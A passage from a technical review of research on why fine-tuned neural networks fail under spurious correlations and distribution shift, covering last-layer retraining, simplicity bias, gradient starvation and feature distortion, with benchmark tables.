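2. Discard the head, freeze the feature extractor and compute the features of a separate set of examples whose groups are known. Rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Draw a balanced set by keeping every example from the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others. On Waterbirds this gives about 500 images.
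4. Fit a regularised logistic regression to the balanced set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random samples, and average the ten sets of weights.

With two classes labelled +1 and −1, step 4 chooses the head v that minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ v · g(xᵢ))) + λ Σ |vⱼ|.

The first sum is small when the score v · g(x) has the same sign as the label and is far from zero. The second is a penalty that sets many of the weights to exactly zero. The penalty matters because 500 images are too few to determine 2,048 weights. Kirichenko and colleagues chose its strength λ by fitting the head to half of the group-labelled data and picking the value that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half.

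DFR's accuracy depends considerably on the details of the method. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 92.9% to 87.7%. On CelebA, averaging three balanced draws instead of using one raised accuracy from about 85% to 88.6%. DFR discards the surplus examples from the large groups, and when Kirichenko and colleagues instead kept all the examples and sampled the small groups more often, accuracy on CelebA was only 67.7%.

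Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, had already corrected errors on subgroups by refitting the head or adjusting the classifier's threshold. Kirichenko and colleagues say the earlier method reused part of the training data, while the main version of DFR uses examples the network has not seen. When they tried DFR with training examples, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 88.3% to 80.7%.

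They attribute the difference to the network having already fitted the rare training examples, so that the features of those examples no longer resemble the features of new ones from the same group. A head fitted to the training examples therefore works poorly on the test examples. This change in the features is itself uneven, though between seen and unseen examples rather than between ID and OOD inputs.

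### Results on images and text

Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the network must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, the network classifies online comments as toxic or not, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are spuriously correlated with toxicity.

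For comparison, they used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues had introduced along with Waterbirds. It trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training example.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | DFR, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
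| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

(The averages are weighted by the size of each group in the training data.)

On three of the four datasets, a new linear head did about as well as, or better than, retraining the whole network with group DRO. On MultiNLI it recovered about three-quarters of group DRO's gain. As in the worked example, the improvement came with a drop in average accuracy, of between 1 and 5 points.

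DFR had an advantage over most of its competitors because it fitted the head to group-labelled validation data, which they used only to choose settings. Spread Spurious Attribute is a fairer comparison because it had access to the same labels. It did slightly worse than DFR on Waterbirds and CivilComments and slightly better on CelebA and MultiNLI.

Other experiments are more informative than the benchmark ranking about what the features contain. In one, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the data used to train the feature extractor, then refit the head on the group-balanced training data. On Waterbirds, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%. On CivilComments, where every toxic comment in the reduced data mentioned one of the groups and no harmless comment did, refitting raised it from 8.4% to 66.5%. The feature extractors were trained without any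 counterexamples to the spurious rule, yet their features supported a much better rule.

In another experiment, they varied the learning rate, regularisation, batch size and image augmentation in the original training on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before refitting and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. A network's worst-group accuracy before refitting can therefore be a very poor guide to the quality of its features.

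The balanced data alone do not explain the repair. Kirichenko and colleagues also fine-tuned an ImageNet network only on the balanced validation images. It reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about 4 points below DFR on each. The features learned from the skewed data therefore helped, although the original head had used them badly.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

The designers of these benchmarks chose the spurious feature in advance. To test less artificial cases, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted new heads to the frozen features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The network had not been fine-tuned further, so these experiments concern how a head uses features, not whether fine-tuning damages them.

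The first set of experiments used ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories. A head fitted to ordinary photographs classified 92% of objects correctly against a black background but only 86% against random backgrounds. Refitting the head on images with random backgrounds reduced the network's reliance on backgrounds but did not eliminate it. Changing the background left the prediction unchanged for 92.4% of images, up from 87.5%. When the object and background suggested different categories, the network chose the background's category 11.2% of the time, down from 14.8%.

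Reliance on texture was harder to correct. When an image combines the shape of one category with the texture of another, the standard network predicts the shape's category in only 21.4% of the cases where it predicts either one. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its head on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with the original textures replaced, and the figure rose to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on the stylised images reached 81.4%. The new head closed only about a fifth of the gap and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

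Refitting on a mixture of ordinary and stylised images gave a better compromise. The refitted network followed the shape in 30.6% of cases, lost only 1.5 points on ImageNet and gained 3.4 points on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, reaching 27.2%. Training the whole network on the same mixture gave a similar 27.6% on ImageNet-R, but did clearly better on photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions, scoring 45.7% against the refitted network's 40.7%. The standard network's features were good enough for some of the available improvement, but not all of it.

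### Refitting the head with data from a new domain

The Waterbirds results concern familiar birds and backgrounds in new proportions. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked whether fine-tuned features are also good enough when the test images come from a new source, which is closer to the setting where Kumar and colleagues blamed distortion.

Rosenfeld and colleagues used datasets from DomainBed, a standard suite of out-of-distribution tests. Each dataset has several domains, such as the photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM on all the domains except one, froze the features, and fitted a new head on the training domains and the held-out domain together. They then tested it on other images from the held-out domain. They call this procedure "cheating" because a real engineer would have no labelled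 images from the new domain. It measures how well a linear head could do with the existing features.

They compared the result with a network trained end to end on all the domains, including the test domain, whose accuracy is roughly what one could hope for without a shift. The new head alone improved on the best existing methods by around 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually came close to the end-to-end network and sometimes did better, though on a few domains it was about 5 points behind.

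A ResNet-50 produces so many features that a linear head might succeed on almost any task, even if fine-tuning had taught the network nothing relevant. To check for this, Rosenfeld and colleagues also fitted a head in the same way to the pretrained network's features before fine-tuning. That head did not reliably perform well, so fine-tuning on the other domains had made the features more useful for the new one.

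This seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' finding that pretrained features worked better out of distribution than fine-tuned ones, but the two experiments fitted their heads to different data. Kumar and colleagues used only the original training data, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues also used labelled images from the test domain. Fine-tuning may well improve the features for a new domain while making it harder to fit a suitable head using only the original training data.

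The practical problem is finding that head without labels from the new domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed DARE, which multiplies the features of each training domain e by Σₑ^(−1/2), where Σₑ is their covariance matrix, so that every domain has the same spread in all directions. DARE also constrains the head to give every category equal probability on a domain's average features. For an unseen domain, it uses the average of the training domains' adjustments.

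In a separate comparison without access to the test domain, DARE improved on an ordinary head by about 3 points on each domain of Office-Home, a dataset of household and office objects. On one domain of another dataset, VLCS, it was 3.6 points worse. The experiments are not directly comparable, but the Office-Home gains are far smaller than the 10 to 15 points from refitting with labelled test-domain data, which suggests that good features do not make the right head easy to find without such data.

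### What group-robust training changes

If ordinary training already produces good core features, methods such as group DRO must owe their success to something else. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. (The study shares its main authors with the original work on DFR, so it is an extension and not an independent replication.)

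On Waterbirds, the ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 90.6% for group DRO. Refitting both heads changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. If group DRO had produced better features for the birds, some of its advantage should have remained. Across the datasets tested, no group-robust method kept an advantage of more than 1 or 2 points over ERM once both had new heads.

Refitting the heads of the best group DRO networks did not improve them, which supports the same conclusion because it suggests that the heads were already close to optimal. The exception was a version of the satellite dataset FMoW whose test images were also more recent than its training images, so the new head could adapt to the change of date as well.

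Early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), two common precautions against spurious features, seem to work mainly by keeping the head from relying too heavily on those features. Early stopping often raised the worst-group accuracy of the group-robust methods considerably, but it made little difference after a refit. Weight decay had a similar effect. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting, about 5 points below the best, and the highest afterwards.

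In the chest X-ray task, networks had to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious feature was the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Here, however, Izmailov and colleagues found that refitting the head often failed to improve the networks, perhaps because the heads already weighted the features correctly. A known spurious correlation in the data does not guarantee that the head causes the failure.

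### Where the good features come from

Pretraining and architecture affected the features much more than the training method did. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on FMoW and the X-rays. On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after a refit rose almost linearly with average accuracy across models. Convolutional networks and vision transformers did not differ noticeably in this respect.

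The best results came from fine-tuning ConvNeXt, a convolutional network newer than ResNet-50 and pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. With ERM and a new head, it reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, both above the best published results at the time. On FMoW, a smaller ConvNeXt set a record with 50.6% accuracy in the worst region, so about half of the images there were still misclassified despite good pretraining and a balanced head.

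Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, had found a compatible pattern without refitting any heads. Under ERM, larger models did no worse on the worst group than smaller ones, and larger pretrained models did consistently better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Their comparison does not show whether better features or better heads explain the gains, but it counts against the worry that large networks are especially prone to neglect rare groups.

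Kirichenko and colleagues fitted balanced heads to three kinds of ResNet-50 to separate what a network learns in pretraining from what it learns in fine-tuning.

| Feature extractor | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, not fine-tuned | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Trained from random weights on the dataset | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned | 92.9% | 88.3% |

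On Waterbirds, most of the useful features came from ImageNet, because the Waterbirds training set is too small to teach a network much about birds from scratch. CelebA's training set is more than 30 times larger, so the network could learn most of what it needed without pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues saw the effect of pretraining even more clearly with a large ConvNeXt, whose refitted accuracy on Waterbirds was 94.0% before fine-tuning and 94.3% after. They concluded that Waterbirds is a poor test of how well a method learns features, especially with large-scale pretraining.

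The comparison between the first and last rows, however, is relevant to the dispute over fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had destroyed much of the information needed to recognise birds or hair colour, the refitted accuracy should have fallen. It rose by 4 points on Waterbirds and 15 on CelebA. This is good evidence that feature loss did not cause the failures on these two in-support shifts, although how much a successful refit proves about the original network is disputed.

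Fine-tuning preserved some features better than others. Izmailov and colleagues also fitted heads to predict the spurious attribute instead of the label. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode during fine-tuning in many of the models, even though it was correlated with hair colour in the training data. They found no consistent change in how well a new head could decode the background in Waterbirds or the region in FMoW.

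## The case that training suppresses features it does not need

A third explanation for poor OOD performance is that training stops developing a feature once a simpler one fits the labels, so the network lacks the feature it needs when the simpler one fails. For example, when the digits in the Dominoes images predicted every label, the networks did not develop good features for cars and trucks.

"Suppression" can mean that a feature never develops or that an existing feature fades during training. The difference matters most for a pretrained network, which starts with many useful features. A new head could still use a pretrained feature that had stopped developing, but not one that had faded away.

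### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and neglect others. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features predicted the label. A straight line could separate the classes on the simplest feature, while the harder ones needed a boundary with several segments. The trained networks relied on the simplest feature alone, even when a harder one predicted the label just as well.

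They found the same with images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. Shuffling the photographs among the test images did not change accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. This shows that the predictions depended on the digits, but not whether the vehicle feature could have been recovered from the representation with a new head.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, tested how easily a linear classifier could decode features from a network's representations before and after training. They used synthetic data to control how well each feature predicted the label. When two features predicted the label equally well, the networks mainly represented the one that had been easier to decode before training. Features unrelated to the label became harder to decode but did not disappear. In some cases, an easy feature that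 predicted the label weakly suppressed a harder one that predicted it strongly.

### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Starvation*, traced the neglect of predictive features to the loss function. The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the network's score in favour of the correct label. The size of its gradient is

1/(1 + e^m),

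which is also the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. It is 0.5 when m is 0 and only 0.0067 when m is 5. The gradient depends on the total margin and not on which feature produced it, so a simple feature that raises the margin leaves less gradient for every other feature.

For example, suppose a core feature and a spurious feature both agree with the label on every training example. The core feature is 1 or −1, and the spurious feature is 2 or −2, which makes it easier to learn. Each feature's contribution to the margin is its size times w times v, where w is how strongly the feature extractor represents the feature and v is the feature's weight in the head.

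If training starts from scratch with every weight at 0.1, v and w speed up each other's growth. Under gradient flow, when the core feature's two weights have each grown by some factor, the spurious feature's weights have each grown by the square of that factor. The spurious feature is only twice as large as the core feature, but when the margin reaches 5, it contributes about 31 times as much (4.84 versus 0.16).

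A pretrained network's extractor may already represent both features. The table shows what happens if both start with w = 1 and the new head starts at zero.

| Starting point | Core feature's strength in the extractor, before and after | Core contribution to the margin | Spurious contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small weights, core feature only | 0.1 to 2.24 | 5.00 | none |
| Small weights, both features | 0.1 to 0.39 | 0.16 | 4.84 |
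| Pretrained extractor, both features | 1 to 1.15 | 0.66 | 4.34 |

In the network trained from scratch, the spurious feature leaves the core feature poorly developed. In the pretrained network, the core feature stays at least as strong as before, but the head makes little use of it, which is underutilisation. Gradient starvation alone therefore predicts that fine-tuning may fail to develop new features, not that it will erase pretrained ones. Weight decay could still gradually erode a pretrained feature if the gradient is too small to maintain it.

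Pezeshki and colleagues derived their theory for a linear approximation to a network near its initial weights. They proposed penalising large scores, which keeps the margin from growing so much that the gradient vanishes.

### What exceptions to the spurious rule change

In the example, the spurious feature was always right. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated what happens when it agrees with the label in only a fraction λ of the examples. If the network has learned the best rule that uses only the spurious feature, the gradient that develops the core feature falls to

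4λ(1 − λ)

of the size it would have with no spurious correlation.

At λ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the network assigns 95% probability to the label that the spurious feature predicts. The gradient's size is 0.05 on the 95% of examples where the feature is right and 0.95 on the 5% where it is wrong. The average is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, or 19% of the initial 0.5, and half of it comes from the 5% of examples where the feature is wrong.

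The fraction is 36% when λ is 0.9 and about 4% when λ is 0.99. It reaches zero only when the correlation is perfect, so if there are any exceptions, the core feature should continue to develop, but more slowly.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on artificial data made of strings of 1s and −1s. In their main type of task, the core feature was the product of one set of entries, which was also the label, and the spurious feature was the product of a smaller set. Products of more entries are harder to learn, so the size of each set controls how hard its feature is to learn. They trained a small network from random weights on a continuous supply of new examples.

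Stronger correlations and simpler spurious features both delayed learning of the core feature, and the delay grew sharply once the correlation strength λ passed about 0.8. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning. The network still learned the core feature perfectly in the end, even at λ = 0.99. With limited training examples, however, the delay became a lasting failure in many runs, which ended with a poor version of the core feature.

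### Which feature comes first

A spurious feature has to be easier to learn if it is to develop before the core feature, because it predicts the label less reliably. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for this. If β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, the network learns the spurious feature faster at first when

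β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

On Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of training images (α = 0.95), the background needs to be only about 11% stronger than the bird. At α = 0.75, it would have to be more than twice as strong.

The condition also implies that performance on the rare groups worsens early in training. While the spurious feature develops faster, the expected loss falls on ordinary examples but rises above its starting value of log 2 on the rare groups.

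The theory assumes a very wide network with random initial weights and separate parameters for the two features, and it describes only the start of training. Fazla and Hashemi also do not define feature strength for real images, so the condition cannot be used to predict whether a network will learn birds or backgrounds first. When they trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, its scores for landbirds' backgrounds settled much sooner than its scores for the birds.

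The spurious feature does not always develop before the core feature. Qiu and colleagues also used tasks in which learning the simpler parts of a feature helps the network learn the harder parts, and on these tasks the core and spurious features developed at the same time. This is a problem for methods that train a network briefly and treat its mistakes as examples of the rare groups, because they rely on only the spurious feature having developed by then.

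### Separate groups of units

In the artificial tasks, Qiu and colleagues could inspect the weights to see which inputs each hidden unit used. Some units specialised in the spurious feature early, and others learned the core feature later. The spurious units usually did not switch, and when the spurious correlation was strong, they remained active even after the network had learned the core feature.

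Refitting the head on balanced data mainly reduced the weights on the spurious units. The average weight on core units was 1.6 times that on spurious units before the refit and 57 times afterwards. The refit helped most early in training, when the core feature was only partly developed. Suppression and underutilisation can therefore occur in the same run, when the core feature develops slowly and the head then gives it too little weight.

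The evidence for separate groups is weaker in real images. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues fitted one head to predict the bird and another to predict the background. The bird head had substantial weights on 135 features and the background head on 72. They had 6 features in common, while two random selections of those sizes from the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 would share about 5. The small overlap is compatible with separate groups, but it does not show that training created them.

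### What a single training run leaves out

*Learning Useful Representations for Shifting Tasks and Distributions* (Zhang and Bottou, 2022) applies a similar argument to the whole representation. The training objective does not favour accumulating features that do not further improve performance on the training task. If different sets of features work equally well for that task, a single run is unlikely to learn them all, even though some of the missing ones might be valuable for another task.

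To test this, they trained several networks that differed only in their random seed, then joined the networks' feature vectors into one. The combined features were little better than one network's features on the original task, but substantially better on new tasks and distributions. The combined features also outperformed a single network of equivalent size, so the extra capacity does not explain the improvement.

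The result suggests that the runs had learned different features. This is also one reason a pretrained network may lack useful features before fine-tuning begins.

### When the core feature is noisy

*Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that fine-tuning can make pretrained features less useful in this way. It argues that ordinary training learns the core feature well only if that feature's noise, meaning the random part of its relationship with the label, is much smaller than the spurious feature's noise. On Waterbirds, the core noise is zero and the spurious noise, which is how often the background is misleading, is 5%.

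In their linear model, the weights that minimise the training loss give the core feature a share of

η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²),

where η_core² and η_spu² are the variances of the two kinds of noise. If the core feature's noise has four times the variance, its share is only 0.2 and the spurious feature's share is 0.8.

Refitting the head may not solve this, because the model has fewer features than inputs and may have mixed the core and spurious signals into one feature. To restore the core signal to full strength, the new head would have to multiply the feature by 5, which would also raise the spurious part from 0.8 to 4. That part is only noise on test data, where the spurious correlation is gone.

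Ye and colleagues proved that if training runs long enough and the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after a refit is at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the lowest possible error. If the core noise has a quarter of the spurious noise's variance, the error is at most 25% above the minimum. When the core noise is much larger than the spurious noise, the error can be many times the minimum.

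The proof assumes random initial weights, but the experiments used networks pretrained on ImageNet. For Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues flipped some labels to add core noise while keeping the spurious noise at 5%. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, refitted its head on data in which bird and background were unrelated, and tested it on correctly labelled images. For comparison, they also refitted and tested a head on the pretrained features without fine-tuning.

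| Core noise | Fine-tuned features | Pretrained features | Half frozen, half fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 94.8% |
| 2% | 93.6% | 92.9% | 94.3% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| 8% | 88.5% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

(The figures are worst-group accuracies after a refit. The groups here depend only on the background, so the figures are not comparable with the earlier Waterbirds results.)

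Without core noise, fine-tuning improved the features by 1.8 points. With 10% core noise, it made them 5.5 points worse. It went from helping to hurting as the core noise passed the 5% spurious noise. Both refits used equally noisy labels, so the difference must come from the features. Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning improves features on Waterbirds may depend on how reliably the bird determines the label.

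Wrong labels might damage features even without a spurious correlation, since the network has to fit them somehow. An experiment by Ye and colleagues makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on Dominoes images, varying the core noise and the spurious noise separately. Fine-tuning improved refitted accuracy by 6.7 points when the core noise was smaller. The benefit shrank as the core noise rose and as the spurious noise fell, and in the worst case fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 12 points. Label noise alone would not explain why a more reliable spurious feature makes the core feature harder to recover.

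The effect was smaller on CelebA, where 10% core noise reduced the benefit of fine-tuning from 2.5 points to 0.5.

Freeze then Train, the method in the last column of the table, keeps a compressed copy of the pretrained features fixed and fine-tunes the remaining features. Ye and colleagues also tested a version that freezes a quarter of the features, using three domain-shift datasets, PACS, Office-Home and VLCS. After the head was refitted on the new domain, this version averaged 2 to 3 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently made some useful pretrained information harder to use, even without added label noise.

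### Fine-tuning on a single domain

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that fine-tuning a pretrained network on a single domain pushes it, whatever its initial weights, towards a representation that keeps the information needed for the labels and as little else as possible. The paper proves that such a representation contains no information about the domain. If every training image is a microscope slide of colon tissue, for example, the fact that an image is a slide does not help the network to distinguish the classes, so the representation would not include it.

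To test this, they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, on 11 datasets, each from a single domain such as satellite images or food. They measured OOD detection, the ability to recognise that an input belongs to none of the training classes, and did not measure OOD accuracy.

Fine-tuning DINOv2 made inputs from other domains harder to detect, but unfamiliar classes from the same domain easier to detect. With a detector that compares each image with its nearest neighbours among the training images, the false-positive rate on inputs from other domains was 0.9% using the frozen pretrained features and 25.4% using the fine-tuned ones. (Both figures are averages over ten of the datasets, at the threshold where the detector has a true-positive rate of 95%.) For unfamiliar classes from the same domain, fine-tuning lowered the false-positive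 rate from 79.7% to 61.9%.

The experiments show only a partial collapse. Random guessing would give a false-positive rate of 95% at this threshold, so the fine-tuned features still contained a good deal of information about the domain. A different detector reduced the rate on the same fine-tuned network to 18.5%, which suggests that part of the problem was how the first detector used the features. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that information may be present but poorly used.

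Worse detection also does not imply worse accuracy. A network that ignored the difference between photographs and sketches would be poor at detecting sketches, but it might classify them better for the same reason.

### Random and pretrained starting weights

Much of the seemingly extensive evidence for suppression comes from networks that had no pretrained features. Only experiments that began with pretrained weights provide direct evidence about fine-tuning.

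| Work | Starting weights | What it examined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and colleagues | Random | Which features the predictions depend on |
| Hermann and Lampinen | Random | How easily a linear classifier can decode each feature |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Random in the theory | How one feature slows the learning of others |
| Zhang and Bottou | Random | What several training runs learn between them |
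| Qiu and colleagues | Random in the theory and artificial tasks, both kinds for images | When core and spurious features develop |
| Fazla and Hashemi | Random in the theory | Which feature develops faster at first |
| Ye and colleagues | Random in the theory, pretrained in the experiments | Accuracy after refitting the head |
| Yang and colleagues | Pretrained in the main comparison | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

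How much a network relies on a spurious feature depends heavily on its starting weights. Qiu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on Dominoes images from both random and ImageNet weights. The pretrained networks relied little on the spurious feature throughout training, even when it was very simple or strongly correlated with the label. Results from random weights may therefore exaggerate how much a simple feature interferes with other features during fine-tuning.

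Defenders of the underutilisation account also reply that realistic spurious correlations have exceptions. Even rare exceptions were enough in Kirichenko and colleagues' Dominoes experiments, as the gradient calculation would suggest. On this view, the extreme results of Shah and colleagues depend on a perfect correlation that real data seldom contain.

The reply is persuasive for the original Waterbirds, but exceptions do not guarantee a good core feature. In the noisy version, the background was also wrong in 5% of the training images, yet fine-tuning still made the bird features less useful. The reply also depends on the training data containing exceptions. In Living-17, a feature that identifies only black bears and sloth bears has no exceptions in training, so nothing in the fine-tuning loss favours developing, or even keeping, a feature that would also identify polar bears.

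## Are the features still there? What refitting the last layer shows

DFR's success on Waterbirds is evidence against feature loss, but a new head can succeed under either distortion or underutilisation. Distinguishing between those two requires fitting the same kinds of head to the pretrained features as well.

### Four accuracies

The full test pairs each of two feature extractors, pretrained and fine-tuned, with heads trained on two sources of data. The first is the fine-tuning data, with any misleading correlations or gaps. The second is data that resemble the test conditions, such as a group-balanced set or labelled images from the new domain. This gives four accuracies on the same OOD test, and each explanation predicts a different pattern.

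| Explanation | Pretrained features, head from fine-tuning data | Pretrained features, head from balanced or target data | Fine-tuned features, head from fine-tuning data | Fine-tuned features, head from balanced or target data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distortion | Works | Works | Fails | May work or fail |
| Underutilisation | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |
| Loss | May work or fail | Works | Fails | Fails |
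| Feature never learned | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Linear probing, which fits a head to the frozen pretrained features, distinguishes distortion from underutilisation. It should work if the damage comes from changes in the features, but fail if the fine-tuning data produce a poor head even on pretrained features, as the underutilisation account holds. Refitting the head of the fine-tuned network distinguishes underutilisation from loss of the features.

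The table has no separate row for suppression because a pretrained feature that fades during fine-tuning produces the same pattern as loss, and a feature that never develops produces the pattern in the last row.

Real results are less clear-cut than this, because several processes can operate at once and "works" is a matter of degree. Linear probing could also beat fine-tuning because fine-tuning strengthened a spurious feature that was weak in the pretrained network. In the table, this result would look like distortion even if every core feature were intact.

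### Filling in the grid

In *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) froze 18 pretrained networks that had never been fine-tuned on Waterbirds and trained only a linear classifier on each, using the skewed Waterbirds data. With an ImageNet ResNet-50, the worst-group accuracy was 69.7%.

The table combines this with ResNet-50 results from other studies. The remaining Waterbirds figures come from Izmailov and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues, the CelebA figures from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the Living-17 and DomainNet figures from Kumar and colleagues.

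| Test | Pretrained features, head from fine-tuning data | Pretrained features, head from balanced or target data | Fine-tuned features, head from fine-tuning data | Fine-tuned features, head from balanced or target data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 69.7% | 88.2–88.7% | 68.8–74.9% | 91.1–92.9% |
| CelebA, worst group | Empty | 73.1% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Living-17, OOD | 82.2% | Empty | 77.8% | Empty |
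| DomainNet, OOD | 79.7% | Empty | 55.5% | Empty |

Waterbirds follows the pattern for underutilisation. A head trained on the skewed data does about as badly on the pretrained features as on the fine-tuned ones, so the failure does not require any change in the features. Training the head on balanced data improves it by roughly 20 points on both sets of features. The four figures come from different training recipes, but the gap between heads trained on skewed and balanced data is much larger than the variation between studies. Mehta and colleagues also chose their classifier's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the 69.7% is, if anything, too high.

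This conclusion may not hold for stronger networks. Mehta and colleagues froze a large vision transformer, pretrained first to predict the hashtags of images and then on ImageNet, and reached 90.1% by fitting a head to the skewed data alone. Size alone did not help much, since a frozen ResNet-152 pretrained only on ImageNet scored 67.1%. They did not fine-tune the transformer on Waterbirds. If doing so lowered its accuracy to, say, 75%, the same dataset would show the pattern for distortion. Izmailov and colleagues did fine-tune a large ConvNeXt, which scored 88.9% before its last layer was refitted and 97.2% after, but they give no score for a frozen ConvNeXt with a head fitted to the skewed data.

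In one case from the same experiments, fine-tuning clearly improved the features. Before the transformer's additional training on ImageNet, a head fitted to the skewed Waterbirds data scored only 82.1%. ImageNet is a broad dataset with many kinds of bird, so this improvement does not conflict with the evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can do harm.

On CelebA, the pretrained features reach only 73.1% even with a head trained on balanced data, and one trained on the skewed data is unlikely to do better. The pretrained network probably lacked good features for hair colour, which makes CelebA a poor test for feature distortion.

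Living-17 and DomainNet show the opposite gap. Linear probing beats fine-tuning, as the distortion account predicts, but these figures don't show whether the fine-tuned features would still support a good head. Filling the two empty cells would require fitting a new head on each extractor, using labelled images of the unfamiliar subtypes for Living-17 and of the photographs and paintings for DomainNet. Rosenfeld and colleagues did something close to this on other datasets and found that a head fitted with target-domain images worked well on fine-tuned features and less reliably on pretrained ones. This is evidence against the loss of useful features under a change of domain, but their networks were trained on several domains, whereas the DomainNet networks were trained only on sketches.

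### Why a successful refit does not rule out distortion

The linear example of distortion shows that the benefit of refitting the head depends heavily on the number of features. Fine-tuning left the network with the single feature (1.132, 0.707) and a head of 0.884, which predicted 0.625 instead of 1 on the OOD input (0, 1). The mean squared error over that input and the training input (1, 0) was 0.070. The best new head, 1.03, predicts 1.17 on the training input and 0.73 on the OOD input, and reduces the error only to 0.051.

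Suppose the pretrained network also had a second feature, (0, 1), which responds only to the second number in the input. Its value on the training input is zero, so its weight in the head has no gradient and stays at zero. The feature doesn't change either, because its gradient is proportional to that weight. Fine-tuning therefore distorts the original feature as before, and the network again predicts 0.625 on the OOD input.

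| Features after fine-tuning | Head | Prediction on (1, 0) | Prediction on (0, 1) | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.132, 0.707) | Original: 0.884 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.070 |
| (1.132, 0.707) | Refitted: 1.03 | 1.17 | 0.73 | 0.051 |
| (1.132, 0.707) and (0, 1) | Original: 0.884 and 0 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.070 |
| (1.132, 0.707) and (0, 1) | Refitted: 0.884 and 0.375 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With two features, refitting removes the whole error by giving the second one a weight of 0.375. The second feature became necessary only because fine-tuning distorted the first. Before fine-tuning, linear probing gave the right answer on both inputs with a weight of zero on the second feature. A researcher who examined only the fine-tuned network would find a useful feature that the head ignored and would diagnose underutilisation rather than distortion. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so refitting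 has many more ways to make this kind of repair.

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) divides test error in a way that makes the distinction more precise. Besides errors on the training domains themselves, a network can fail on a new domain in three ways:

- Test set inseparability means that no head of the chosen type classifies the test domain well, even if it is fitted to that domain. Feature loss would cause this.
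- Training-test misalignment means that good heads exist for the training and test domains separately, but no single head suits both. The distorted network with one feature is an example.
- Classifier non-invariance means that a head suitable for both exists but training did not find it. Underutilisation is of this kind, and so is the distorted network with two features.

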